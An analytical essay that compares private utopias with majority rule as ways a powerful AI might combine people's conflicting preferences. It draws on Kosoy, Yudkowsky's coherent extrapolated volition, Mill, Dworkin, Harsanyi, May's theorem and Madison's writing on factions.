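# Private utopias versus majority rule: who decides how people live when an AI arranges the outcome for everyone

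## The question and where it comes from

The dispute between private utopias and majority rule concerns a hypothetical decision. A very capable AI is about to settle the future on behalf of everyone alive, and people disagree about how others should live. Suppose most of them find gay sex disgusting and want it to happen nowhere, even among people they will never meet. The AI could give the majority what it wants, or it could let each person's wishes apply only to that person's own life. In the second case, people who want gay sex could still have it, and the majority would have to live with knowing that.

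Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), raised this case in an online exchange in 2021 and sided with the minority. She would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away than let other people control her life.

The exchange had started with a different fear, raised by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophy and AI. He argued that few people examine their moral beliefs as philosophers do, and that most hold whatever beliefs gain them status in their group. If so, an AI that served people faithfully could still cause suffering or waste on an enormous scale. Kosoy answered that, given a reasonable way of combining people's wishes, the future should be at least as good as one in which the AI builds every person a private utopia. A private utopia is a part of the future arranged to suit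 one person and as isolated from the rest as that person wishes, though groups that agree can share one.

Dai raised two worries. The first is that private worlds may contain victims. Isolating the worlds protects the neighbours but not the people inside, and an owner might want simulated enemies to punish or a crowd of low-status people to lord over. Kosoy would forbid simulating anyone already alive without that person's consent, but she conceded that the AI could still create new minds to make up the crowd, and that this could be bad. The second worry concerns people who care about the future as a whole. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible to exist, or as little suffering, may see a universe divided into private worlds as a nearly total loss, however pleasant their own world is.

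### Why one settlement differs from ordinary politics

Majorities have long made laws against minority practices, but people could still break them in private, move somewhere else, or wait until a new generation thought differently. An AI that arranges the outcome for everyone might remove all three options.

In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, an essay against mass surveillance, Marlinspike (2013) argued that law-breaking can help change what voters want. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal there until 2001. If the police had caught and jailed every offender at once since the 1850s, voters would never have seen a same-sex relationship, and Marlinspike doubted that they could have come to favour same-sex marriage. He reasoned that living under an arrangement shapes what people want in a way that discussing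 alternatives cannot. This is conjecture, because there are no real cases of perfect enforcement to test it on. But it closely fits the opening example. If the AI enforces the majority's disgust without exception, it also removes the experience that might have changed the majority's mind.

People can move away from laws they dislike only if somewhere else has different laws. Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana while other American states still banned it, so people who lived under a ban could move there. The survey of definitions *what is lock in* describes the opposite extreme using Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If an AI fills that position and its values never change, those values are locked in under the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates on Earth.

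Waiting may not undo an early arrangement. The essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* observes that death has so far limited how long values stay entrenched, because new generations replace the old. Longer lives would weaken that limit. An AI that enforced a constitution could also keep applying the founders' interpretation indefinitely, as though Madison and Hamilton still judged every American case. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives one in the first allocation could hold it for as long as they like.

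All of this assumes technology that does not exist. Not everyone in the 2021 exchange assumed the arrangement would be permanent. One participant expected people to keep their autonomy and revise their private worlds over time, with advice from a capable AI. Kosoy treated the settlement as deciding the outcome once and for all, at least in the mathematical ideal that a real procedure would approximate. Permanence would then be a problem for both sides, because a ban on a harmless practice would last for ever, and so would a badly drawn boundary around a private world with victims in it.

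### Utility functions, aggregation and Pareto improvements

Kosoy's proposals use the language of economics. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. In the standard theory, the numbers also rank gambles by their average, so an even chance of an outcome worth 6 or one worth 10 is worth 8. People's actual preferences fit this theory only roughly. For example, someone may prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because they run in a circle.

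*Preference aggregation* means any rule that takes many people's preferences and returns one choice, such as voting or adding up utilities. The AI's *users* are the people whose preferences it takes as input. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off by their own preferences and no one worse off.

An example from the 2021 exchange shows how the three are related. Alice and Bob each have a private utopia containing something that its owner barely cares about but the other finds repellent. Suppose each of them values an undisturbed world at 10, loses 3 from knowing that the other's repellent thing exists, and would lose only 1 by giving up their own.

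| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep theirs | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Only Alice gives hers up | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Only Bob gives his up | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Both give theirs up | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If both start by keeping what they have, giving up both things raises each of them from 7 to 9. This is a Pareto improvement and also gives the highest sum. If only Alice gives up hers, the sum still rises, but she drops from 7 to 6, so the change is not a Pareto improvement.

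The two standards require different information. A utility function has no natural unit, so Bob's numbers could all be ten times larger and still describe the same preferences. That change would leave the Pareto verdicts the same but alter the sums. "Only Alice gives hers up" would now score 106 against 99 for "both give theirs up", so under a rule that maximises the sum, Alice alone would have to give hers up. Any method that weighs one person's loss against another's gain has to fix a common scale first, and people can dispute which scale to use.

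Pareto improvements avoid that fight but don't settle the opening case. If gay sex happens nowhere and is then allowed in one remote private utopia, the couple there gain, but the majority who wanted it to happen nowhere are worse off by their own preferences. Reversing the change makes the couple worse off. Neither change is a Pareto improvement unless the majority's preference about strangers doesn't count, and much of the dispute is over whether it should.

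### An earlier version of the argument

The same disagreement appeared seventeen years earlier. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, had thought longer and had become more like the people they wished to be. In the proposal's name, often shortened to CEV, "volition" means what a person would want, "extrapolated" means after these imagined improvements, and "coherent" means that the AI acts only where the improved wishes agree.

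*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the restriction with two examples. The AI would stop any AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would go on disagreeing about them. The opening case is hard to classify because the wish for there to be no gay sex anywhere might disappear once people understood more, or enough people might keep it.

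Yudkowsky denied that coherence is a simple majority vote. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. He did not claim that this protects every minority. When a questioner, Christian Rovner, objected that a majority might override an inalienable right, Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over people who did not share it. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Kosoy took much the same position in 2021.

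Yudkowsky considered an AI that gives each individual their own wish, but rejected it as a starting point. He argued that separate individuals could not later redesign the rules that divide them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent, whereas a collective procedure could still decide to hand power to individuals. For example, an AI that extrapolated only what a six-month-old wants might never let the baby become an ordinary human, because the idea that babies should grow up belongs to their parents. He also declined to write a bill of rights into the first version, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

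The infant example is a serious problem for anyone who wants to start from individual wishes alone. The argument from reversibility is weaker. A collective procedure can become an individual one only if the people who prevail in it choose that, and a majority that wants to end a practice everywhere has no reason to do so. For the minority, starting collectively may be just as irreversible. Kosoy's proposal lies between the two, since all users take part in a single bargain, which she expects to provide at least private worlds.

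### Three powers that go by the name of veto

People on both sides of this argument want some kind of veto, but the word covers at least three powers with very different effects.

- **Blocking the whole settlement.** Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who looks at the outcome before the AI carries it out and returns a single yes or no. He allowed the builders an off switch and denied them a steering wheel. Arbital describes a variant in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors get an up-or-down vote on the outcome that everyone's extrapolated wishes have produced.
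- **Blocking what others want done to oneself.** This is an *own-life veto*. The gay couple use it if the majority wants the AI to separate them or to alter their desires.
- **Blocking how other people live among themselves.** This is a *veto over others*, and one person or a majority may hold it. A worldwide ban on gay sex is an exercise of it.

Having the first power does not secure the second. A Last Judge can stop a catastrophe, but can only approve or reject the outcome as a whole. If the outcome is splendid for nearly everyone and terrible for one couple, rejecting it would deprive everyone else of it. The first power can, however, be turned into the third, because someone able to block the entire settlement can threaten to do so unless strangers give up a practice. "Everyone gets a veto" may therefore describe a very liberal arrangement or a very intrusive one, depending on which veto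 the speaker means.

### What Kosoy asks of a settlement

Kosoy listed five conditions that she wants a method of combining people's wishes to meet:

1. It is acceptable to her personally.
2. It is acceptable to the vast majority of people, at least if they think it through rationally and argue honestly and in good faith.
3. It is acceptable to key stakeholders.
4. It leaves as few Pareto improvements unused as possible.
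5. It stands out enough from the alternatives that people can coordinate on it.

An outcome meets the modest standard of "acceptable" used here if it is a lot better than paperclips, the stock image for a misaligned AI that kills everyone in pursuit of some pointless goal, and if nobody would find it worth starting a war or an AI race to get something better. The second condition differs from majority rule because it requires only that most people could live with the result, not that they choose what it contains.

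The proviso about honesty in that condition strongly affects which objections count. Kosoy suspects that people profess more concern for distant matters than they have, because doing so wins approval. If she is right, many objections to private utopias are partly for show and a method may discount them, but if she is wrong, the proviso excludes sincere objectors.

Kosoy offered private utopias as a lower bound, not as the best future available. They are easy to picture, and a good method should do at least as well for each user. Alice and Bob, for example, do better than the bound when both give something up. It was also not obvious that every method would reach the bound. Dai asked what would happen if a large bloc wanted to simulate one person in order to punish them, and only the victim and a few others objected. Kosoy responded with a revised procedure whose first round of bargaining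 ignores preferences about other people's experiences. She said the case for the bound was much better under this procedure, but she did not prove it.

Kosoy is confident that the bound is a good one because she thinks people mostly do not care much about what happens far from them, so a private utopia comes close to the best outcome from each person's own point of view. "Far" here means outside one's own life and experience, regardless of physical distance. A stranger's simulated world on a computer in the next room is far, while a daughter on another planet who calls every evening is near. Kosoy gave no data for this judgment. It also has to hold for the people in the opening case, who say they care very much about what strangers do out of their sight.

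## Preferences about one's own life and preferences about other people's lives

Kosoy's defence of private utopias assumes that people care mostly about their own lives, and that an AI can distinguish their wishes about their own lives from their wishes about other people's. Philosophers and economists have tried to make this distinction since the nineteenth century, usually to stop a majority from dictating how a minority lives.

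### An exact definition and five hard cases

An *own-life preference* is about what happens to oneself and what one experiences. A *preference about others* is about how someone else lives, and it can be kind, disapproving or hostile. An outcome can be described as a list of lives, one for each user. Alice has a preference about Bob if she prefers one of two outcomes that differ only in Bob's life. In symbols, this means her utility *u(a, b)*, where *a* is her life and *b* is Bob's, can change when *b* changes and *a* stays the same.

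The test is only as exact as the entries, and someone has to decide what goes into each. In the earlier example, Alice's utility fell from 10 to 7 because she knew that Bob's private utopia contained something repellent. Suppose Bob keeps it but Alice never finds out. If she minded only knowing about it, her utility goes back to 10, and her preference was about her own life. If she minded the thing itself, her utility stays at 7 even though she feels fine, and her preference is about Bob's life. Asking people whether they would be satisfied if such a thing were kept secret from them is a good way to separate the two kinds of preference, though many people would probably find the question hard to answer.

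Preferences about status cause a different problem. Suppose Alice wants to rank first among a hundred people. If her own rank stays fixed, she doesn't care how the other ninety-nine are ranked, so her wish counts as an own-life preference under the test. But it can come true only if the other ninety-nine don't rank first.

Five wishes show where the various ways of drawing the line go wrong:

- A man is disgusted by gay sex and wants it to happen nowhere, even among people he will never see.
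- A mother wants her grown daughter to be happy, and thinks that she would be happier if she left her band and finished her degree.
- A Welsh speaker wants Welsh to survive after his death.
- A woman wants nobody anywhere to suffer torture.
- A man wants to have higher status than the people around him.

A rule that suits private utopias has to ignore the disgust. Almost everyone on both sides would want the rule to give some weight to the wish about torture. The other three preferences are mixed. For example, most people would let the mother care about her daughter but not choose the degree, and would let the last man enjoy respect but not keep others down.

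### Harm to others

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that society may step in when a person's conduct harms the interests of others, above all the interests that law or common understanding ought to treat as rights. Adults should be free to act, and take the consequences, when their conduct affects nobody else or affects others only if they let it. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats Mill's *harm principle* as the classic statement of this liberal view. The principle permits force against people to stop them harming others, but not to make them happier or better.

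One of Mill's arguments is that people have the most at stake in their own lives and know them best, while the public judges from outside. He thought a majority was more often right than wrong about conduct that affects its own members, but "quite as likely to be wrong as right" about what suits other people. This argument would weaken if an AI could find out what suits each person.

Mill's other main argument doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. He described a religious bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's feelings, replies that they ignore his by keeping up their abominable worship. Mill said these two feelings don't have equal standing, any more than a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it.

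Two of Mill's examples come close to the case of the disgusted majority. In the first, a mostly Muslim country bans pork. The majority are revolted by pork and sincerely believe that God forbids it, and the ban persecutes nobody's religion, because no religion requires eating pork. The only sound objection Mill could find was that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. The second example was the Mormons, who had moved to a remote desert and practised polygamy there. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he could not see what right people thousands of miles away had to end it while everyone directly involved seemed satisfied, provided the Mormons attacked nobody and let anyone who was dissatisfied leave.

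Mill expected readers to object that a man who ruins himself also hurts those who depend on him and sets a bad example. He accepted this, but answered that society may act when someone breaks a definite obligation to particular people. It may punish a man for failing to support his family, whether he lost the money through extravagance or through a prudent investment. It should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. He thought freedom was worth any vaguer harm that remained.

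A harder objection is that the argument is circular. The comparison with the thief works because everyone already knows whose purse it is. The majority in the opening case deny that the couple's life is solely the couple's concern, and the harm principle can't settle this, because what counts as harm depends on which rights people have. When a temperance society claimed that the drink trade invaded its members' "social rights", Mill replied that such rights would entitle everyone to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which would justify any interference at all. His reply is a strong reason to want a boundary somewhere, but it doesn't establish where it should be.

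### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied the distinction to preferences instead of conduct. Chang quotes his 1977 definitions, in which a *personal preference* is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities and an *external preference* is for the assignment of goods or opportunities to others. Dworkin's example was a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one, and he may well have both.

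Dworkin argued that utilitarians, who want to satisfy as much preference as possible in total, should count only personal preferences, because counting external ones is a form of double counting. Suppose Ann and Ben equally want the last place on a course. If only personal preferences count, they tie at one each. If Ann's three friends also want her to get the place, and their preferences count in full, she wins four to one. Ben then loses because he is less popular, which Dworkin thought was incompatible with treating him as an equal.

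The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving the friends' wishes out is undercounting. Each friend has one wish, which counts once, so ignoring it treats that friend as less than equal. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase begs the question, since external preferences look like extra votes only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later wrote that he had meant the phrase "to summarize the argument, not to make it".

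Dworkin's fuller argument was about the content of external preferences. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism starts from the claim that everyone's preferences weigh the same, so Dworkin thought a utilitarian official cannot be neutral about a preference that denies this claim. Chang doubts that such neutrality would be a real contradiction. An official could think a political theory false, argue against it, and still count the satisfaction its believers would get from seeing it carried out. But the official would then be harming people to satisfy others who hold a theory he rejects, and his policies would change with the popularity of bad ideas. Chang finds this awkward enough to side with Dworkin.

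Dworkin's argument also excludes both too many preferences and too few. Along with the Nazi's preference, it would exclude preferences based on attractive theories of justice that aren't utilitarian. And it wouldn't exclude the preference of a white man who has no ill will toward black people and no theory about race, but who takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. Chang would exclude this man's preference as well, on the broader ground that it doesn't show equal concern for everyone.

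Dworkin went further and proposed to ignore even personal preferences that depend on external ones. Chang thinks this was a mistake. Some people recycle because they think it right, and find it satisfying. A planner who ignored that satisfaction would see only wasted effort and would have a reason to make them stop. Chang would count moral beliefs when they shape what people want for themselves, but not when they concern how others should live. Someone who doesn't want to come across pornography in the street would then have a claim against public displays of it, but not against what other people watch at home.

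Chang also explains why external preferences must get zero weight, rather than a low weight, to protect minorities of any size. Suppose a ban takes 10,000 units of utility from each member of a minority and gives 1 unit to each of the minority's opponents. The ban raises total utility once opponents outnumber the minority by more than 10,000 to one. If the opponents' disgust counts for only a hundredth as much, the ratio has to exceed a million to one. With eight billion users, a minority of 7,000 would still lose.

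### Excluding ill will

The economist John Harsanyi (1982), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, proposed a narrower exclusion. He defended *preference autonomy*, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. He applied it to the preferences people would have with full information, careful reasoning and a clear head. He still excluded "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", but he counted kind preferences, including people's extra concern for family and friends.

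Harsanyi reasoned that utilitarian duties to other people are based on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but that person's malicious preferences don't count.

Filtering out malice works well for a sadist but badly for the opening case, because people can disapprove without ill will. Some people who want no gay sex anywhere may wish gay people well and believe they would be happier or holier without it. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who noted that someone can think heterosexuality is the only proper form of sex without thinking that anyone matters less. A filter for malice would let such wishes through, and the couple would lose just as much from a ban if it were imposed out of concern rather than spite.

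Harsanyi also had no precise test for which interests are legitimate, and said that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be "a major step forward". Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion *laundering preferences*, and called the rules that remove some preferences before the rest are added up input filters. According to Chang, Goodin would exclude a preference if it conflicts with the reason for adding up preferences in the first place. An essay published by Liberty Fund (2024) gives one such reason, which is that relying on preferences respects people as agents, while relying on a ranking of values would impose a view that many of them dispute. Anyone who accepts this reason has grounds for ignoring a wish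 to overrule how someone else lives.

However, a different reason for counting preferences leads to a different filter. Harsanyi had earlier derived utilitarianism from the rules that self-interested people would choose if they didn't know what their own desires and abilities would be. The philosopher Eric Rakowski complains that utilitarianism abandons its motivating idea if it excludes external preferences. Chang grants that this is correct if Harsanyi's derivation is the motivating idea. Goodin's test therefore shifts the dispute to why preferences count.

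Even a perfect filter doesn't give anyone a right. If the majority's disgust counted for nothing, the couple could still lose their part of the world to people who wanted the space for themselves. The Liberty Fund essay draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between maximising respect for rights and treating rights as limits on what anyone may do. It argues that a utilitarian who values respect for preferences will still override one person's preferences if this satisfies more of other people's. Dworkin wanted both the filter and rights. He argued that a vote can't separate personal from external preferences, so rights to free expression and to free choice in sexual relations are needed to block decisions that external preferences probably determined.

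### Experience and reference

Dworkin never said what a "good" is, and this gap in his definition matters for an AI. If living in a world without gay sex counts as a good that the disgusted man enjoys, then his external preference is also a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps goods that consist in the person's own sensory or physical experience.

This leads to the *experience criterion*, under which whatever a user can observe belongs to that user's life. Kosoy's revised procedure uses a formal version, which assigns each user's experiences to that user and leaves whatever no user experiences open to everyone's preferences. The criterion is attractive because applying it does not require judging anyone's motives. If a man never sees or hears of the couple, his preferences about them do not count as preferences about his own life, whether he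 hates them or prays for them.

Harsanyi was arguing against the theory that people seek only pleasure, but his argument also gives a reason to doubt that experiences capture what people want. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and their own pleasure comes second. Likewise, a mother may mainly want her daughter to be happy. The experience criterion counts the daughter's visits and cheerful phone calls as part of the mother's life, but not the daughter's happiness between calls, so the daughter could satisfy the preferences it counts by pretending to be happy.

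The words "can observe" are also unclear. They might cover everything a person could find out, in which case a majority with good enough telescopes could count what happens in the couple's bedroom as part of its members' own lives. If they cover only what a person does observe, the AI has to decide whether people may insist on looking.

The *reference criterion* counts a preference as being about Steve if it refers to Steve. Cederborg uses it in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* to argue that each person should have influence over the preferences an AI adopts about them. He imagines Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the sort of person who likes doing so. Billions of other people want Dave to stop being that sort of person. They agree with him about everything else, all feel equally strongly, and have no views about autonomy. The AI could change Dave without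 side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will change him, but it would leave him alone if it gave him a say over preferences about himself.

Dave's case is easy to classify because everyone's wish names him. If the others had wanted nobody to crack their knuckles, the wish would have mentioned no one in particular but affected Dave in the same way. A workable criterion has to treat a general wish as a wish about everyone it covers. But then the wish that nobody suffer torture is also about every would-be torturer, who could claim a say in it. Cederborg's rule would need another reason to favor the victim's say over the torturer's, such as that the victim is the one who gets hurt.

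Whether a preference refers to someone also depends on how it is worded, and a utility function only assigns numbers to outcomes. An AI that works with utility functions would have to check whether a person's ranking of outcomes changes when only Steve's life changes. This is the definition at the start of the section, and it again requires someone to decide what counts as part of Steve's life.

### The five wishes compared

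The table applies each criterion to the five wishes. It uses the 1982 version of Harsanyi's criterion and leaves out Goodin's filter, which can't be applied until someone has chosen a reason for counting preferences.

| Wish | Mill | Dworkin | Harsanyi | Experience | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gay sex anywhere | No ground for force | Set aside | Counts unless malicious | Set aside where it concerns other users | About no one, or about everyone it covers |
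| A grown daughter's happiness | Mother may advise but not compel | Set aside | Counts | Only what the mother sees and hears counts | About the daughter |
| Survival of Welsh | May persuade but not compel | Counts only for his own use of Welsh | Counts | Counts for speakers not yet born | About no one |
| No torture anywhere | Ground for force | Set aside | Counts | Set aside where the victims are users | About no one, or about victims and torturers |
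| Higher status than others | No claim on others | Counts if status is a good | Counts unless envious or spiteful | The experience of deference counts | Depends on the wording |

Mill's column has the fewest surprises, partly because he was answering an easier question, which was when society may use force. He left people free to pursue their other wishes by persuasion. An AI that arranges everything also has to decide how much weight to give a wish when no force is involved, for example how much of the world's resources should go to keeping Welsh alive, and the harm principle doesn't help with that.

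Dworkin's rule rightly excludes the disgust, but it also excludes the wishes about the daughter and about torture. It counts the wish for status, although satisfying that wish leaves other people worse off. Harsanyi's rule keeps all the kind wishes and, for the same reason, keeps well-meant disapproval. No filter for motives can separate the mother who wants her daughter to give up the band from the neighbour who sincerely wants the couple to split up.

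The odd results under the experience criterion come from how it treats people who are not users. It excludes the Welsh speaker's wish that his living neighbours go on speaking Welsh, because that wish concerns their experience, but it counts his wish about speakers born two hundred years from now. It also counts the first man's disgust at gay sex among people born later. The criterion protects present minorities from present majorities but, on a literal reading, leaves future people subject to the preferences of both. Under the reference criterion, the wish for Welsh to survive seems to be about no one, although it can come true only if somebody's children grow up speaking it.

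Excluding every preference about others removes kindness along with malice. Chang reports the philosopher Jean Hampton's argument for accepting this. When people try to agree on fair terms, counting their wishes about each other favours those who are loved and disadvantages those who are hated. Ann's three friends disadvantaged Ben in this way. But the argument doesn't apply to kindness that favours no one, such as a wish that nobody be tortured.

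The woman's wish might still be unnecessary. If every possible victim is a user, each already wants not to be tortured, and those own-life preferences count in full. Removing her wish then does little harm, at least if the procedure never sacrifices one user for the benefit of many. It does much more harm if some of those who can suffer are not users, such as animals and minds that an AI creates after the settlement. Their own-life preferences are not counted, so other people's kindness may be their only protection.

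If we keep the kind wishes and remove only the bad ones, someone has to judge which are which. The economist Peter Hammond, whom Chang also cites, accepted this and proposed counting self-interested preferences and those that pass an ethical test. A majority that thinks gay sex is wrong would expect its own wish to pass. Mill's approach avoids this judgment where advice is enough, since a mother who may only advise her daughter can still do her good if the daughter agrees. A prisoner being tortured needs more than advice, and the harm principle permits force against the torturer. Applying that principle requires a judgment about what counts as harm, though few people would dispute that torture does.

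### Norms instead of preferences

All of these proposals start from people's preferences and disagree about which ones to keep. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong place to start. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, on which serving one person means satisfying that person's preferences and serving many people means satisfying some combination of everyone's.

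One of their objections is that people build preferences out of reasons and values, which a utility function leaves out. The mother wants her daughter to leave the band because she believes it makes her daughter unhappy. If it doesn't, she no longer has that reason, but an AI that had stored her wish as a number would go on counting it. They also doubt that people's values always convert into one another at some rate, as a single number requires. Finally, they object that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. This fits the history above, since Mill, Dworkin and Harsanyi all had to bring in a theory of rights, equality or goodwill from outside.

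Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, such as the norms for a good assistant, and that those affected negotiate and agree on these norms. They want many systems serving different purposes, and reject the goal of aligning a single powerful AI with the preferences of humanity as a whole.

Their most useful point for the opening case is that researchers confuse what someone would prefer, all things considered, with what that person thinks a norm should require. A man may wish that gay sex happened nowhere and still think that no AI should prevent it. Kosoy's own position is similar, since she disapproves of some things that she would still allow far away from her. If many people would answer the same way, asking about norms would protect the couple without laundering the man's preferences.

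Some people would say the AI should prevent it, and the couple would disagree. If a norm needs everyone's actual agreement, there may be no norm on the matter, and what happens then depends on what the AI does by default. If it needs only the agreement of people who are being reasonable, someone has to decide whether disgust at a distant practice is a reasonable ground for refusing, which the filters were meant to settle.

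Having many AI systems doesn't remove the difficulty either, because people would still have to settle which system's norms apply in a remote private utopia. Cederborg argues against AIs that follow the will of a group because people disagree about how to resolve disagreements, so billions of them have no single will until someone chooses a rule for combining what they want. People would need such a rule to agree on norms, too.

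## What majority rule does to minorities

Majority vote is the most familiar rule for combining what people want, and there is a mathematical argument that it is the only reasonable rule for choosing between two options. It treats every voter alike, but it also lets 51 people in a hundred decide how the other 49 live.

### The case for majority rule

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only majority rule meets four conditions when a group chooses between two options. The political philosopher Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, states them roughly as follows:

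- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity.** If voters swap votes with each other, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result doesn't move against that option. If the vote was tied before, the option now wins.

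To see why these conditions lead to majority rule, suppose 100 people vote on whether to ban gay sex. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the vote splits 50 to 50 and everyone switches sides, the split is unchanged, so anonymity requires the same result. But neutrality requires the opposite result, and only a tie satisfies both. If one opponent of the ban then switches to supporting it, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and the ban wins 51 to 49.

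Anonymity, the requirement that everyone's vote count equally, is a moral idea as well as a mathematical one. Anyone defending a rule that gave some people's votes more weight would have to explain to everyone else why their views matter less. Majority rule doesn't require this explanation, and people who lose a vote can at least see that their votes counted as much as the winners' did.

The economists Dasgupta and Maskin extended the argument to more than two options. They showed that majority rule is the only voting rule that combines anonymity and neutrality with several other desirable properties, including that nobody can gain by voting insincerely. It keeps these properties as long as majority preferences don't form a cycle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

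Other arguments for majority rule appeal to its results. List describes a theorem, named after Rae and Taylor, in which each voter gets 1 unit of utility if the decision matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting their way. Both assumptions fail for the ban. Under the ban, the couple would lose their relationship, while without it most of the majority would lose only the satisfaction of knowing that a practice had stopped. And a gay person who lives among people disgusted by gay sex does not have an even chance of being in the majority.

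The eighteenth-century French theorist Nicolas de Condorcet gave another argument, which applies when a vote has a correct answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote 64.8 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether gay sex is wrong could use this argument to defend the ban.

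But if voters are right less than half the time, a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. List also points out that if voters copy a few opinion leaders, their majority is no more reliable than a small number of independent people. Dai suspected that most people hold whatever moral beliefs gain them status in their group. If he is right, a billion votes for the ban might reflect very little independent judgment.

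The most practical argument for a common decision is that some matters can't be left to individuals. People who breathe the same air can't each choose how polluted it is, and a common defence protects people whether or not they want it. Even private utopias require a decision about how to divide the universe's resources before anyone can use their share as they like.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network. It does what he wants but sharply increases political polarisation, and he leaves it running. An AI that ran each private utopia exactly as its owner wished could also be directly but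 not socially aligned, if the owners polluted or used up something they shared.

This shows that people need to make some decisions together, but not that a majority should make all of them. A majority that divided the universe's resources could give itself everything. The majority may also say that a distant couple harms them by disgusting them, but Mill rejected this claim when he compared the bigot to a thief.

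### What May's conditions assume

List classifies other voting rules by which of May's conditions they break. Rules that give some voters extra weight break anonymity. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for one option, and otherwise chooses the other by default, breaks neutrality. List thinks breaking neutrality can be justified, for example when a jury presumes a defendant innocent.

Giving people a veto over their own lives breaks anonymity, because a couple's votes about their own relationship then outweigh everyone else's. A rule that permitted a practice unless three quarters of people voted to ban it would break neutrality instead. Defenders of private utopias can therefore accept May's proof but deny that his conditions should apply to this kind of question.

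Everyday cases suggest that they are right to do so for at least some questions. If ten people share a house, a vote is a fair way to choose the colour of the hall, and nobody's vote should count double. Few people would choose the colour of each bedroom this way. May's theorem applies to both votes because it doesn't consider whose room is being painted. We can use it to choose a voting rule once we know that a question belongs to the whole group, but the two sides disagree about which questions do.

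### The fear of an oppressive majority

Supporters of popular government worried about this long before May. In *The Federalist 10*, written in 1787 to defend the proposed American constitution, James Madison defined a *faction* as a group of citizens united by a passion or interest opposed to other citizens' rights or to the interests of the community. Everyone else can outvote a minority faction, but voting gives a majority faction the power to do what it wants to the rest.

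Madison thought majorities oppress minorities because voters and legislators are often judges in their own case. When a legislature passes a law on private debts, creditors and debtors are both judges and parties, and the larger side wins. When a majority taxes a minority too heavily, every shilling it takes is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". He didn't expect conscience to stop this, because he thought moral and religious motives restrain people less as more of them act together.

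Madison considered two ways to remove the causes of faction. Abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself, and giving everyone the same opinions and interests was impossible as long as people reasoned fallibly and were free to do so. He concluded that only the effects of faction could be controlled, either by preventing a majority from sharing the same passion at the same time or by making it unable to act on that passion.

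Madison thought that a majority is less likely to oppress a minority in a large country. A large country contains more groups with different interests, so a majority is less likely to have a common motive for oppressing anyone. If it does have one, its members will find it harder to discover how strong they are and to act together. People with an unjust plan also have reason to distrust each other, and their distrust grows with the number who must cooperate.

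Alexis de Tocqueville's writing on American democracy had made the phrase "tyranny of the majority" familiar, and the idea was commonplace by the time of *On Liberty*. Mill added that a majority can also rule without passing laws. Social pressure usually carries milder penalties than the law, but it "leaves fewer means of escape" because it reaches much further into the details of life. A gay couple in a hostile village may have nothing to fear from the police and still have to hide. An AI that arranged everything could enforce the village's wishes in those same details of life, with the force of law.

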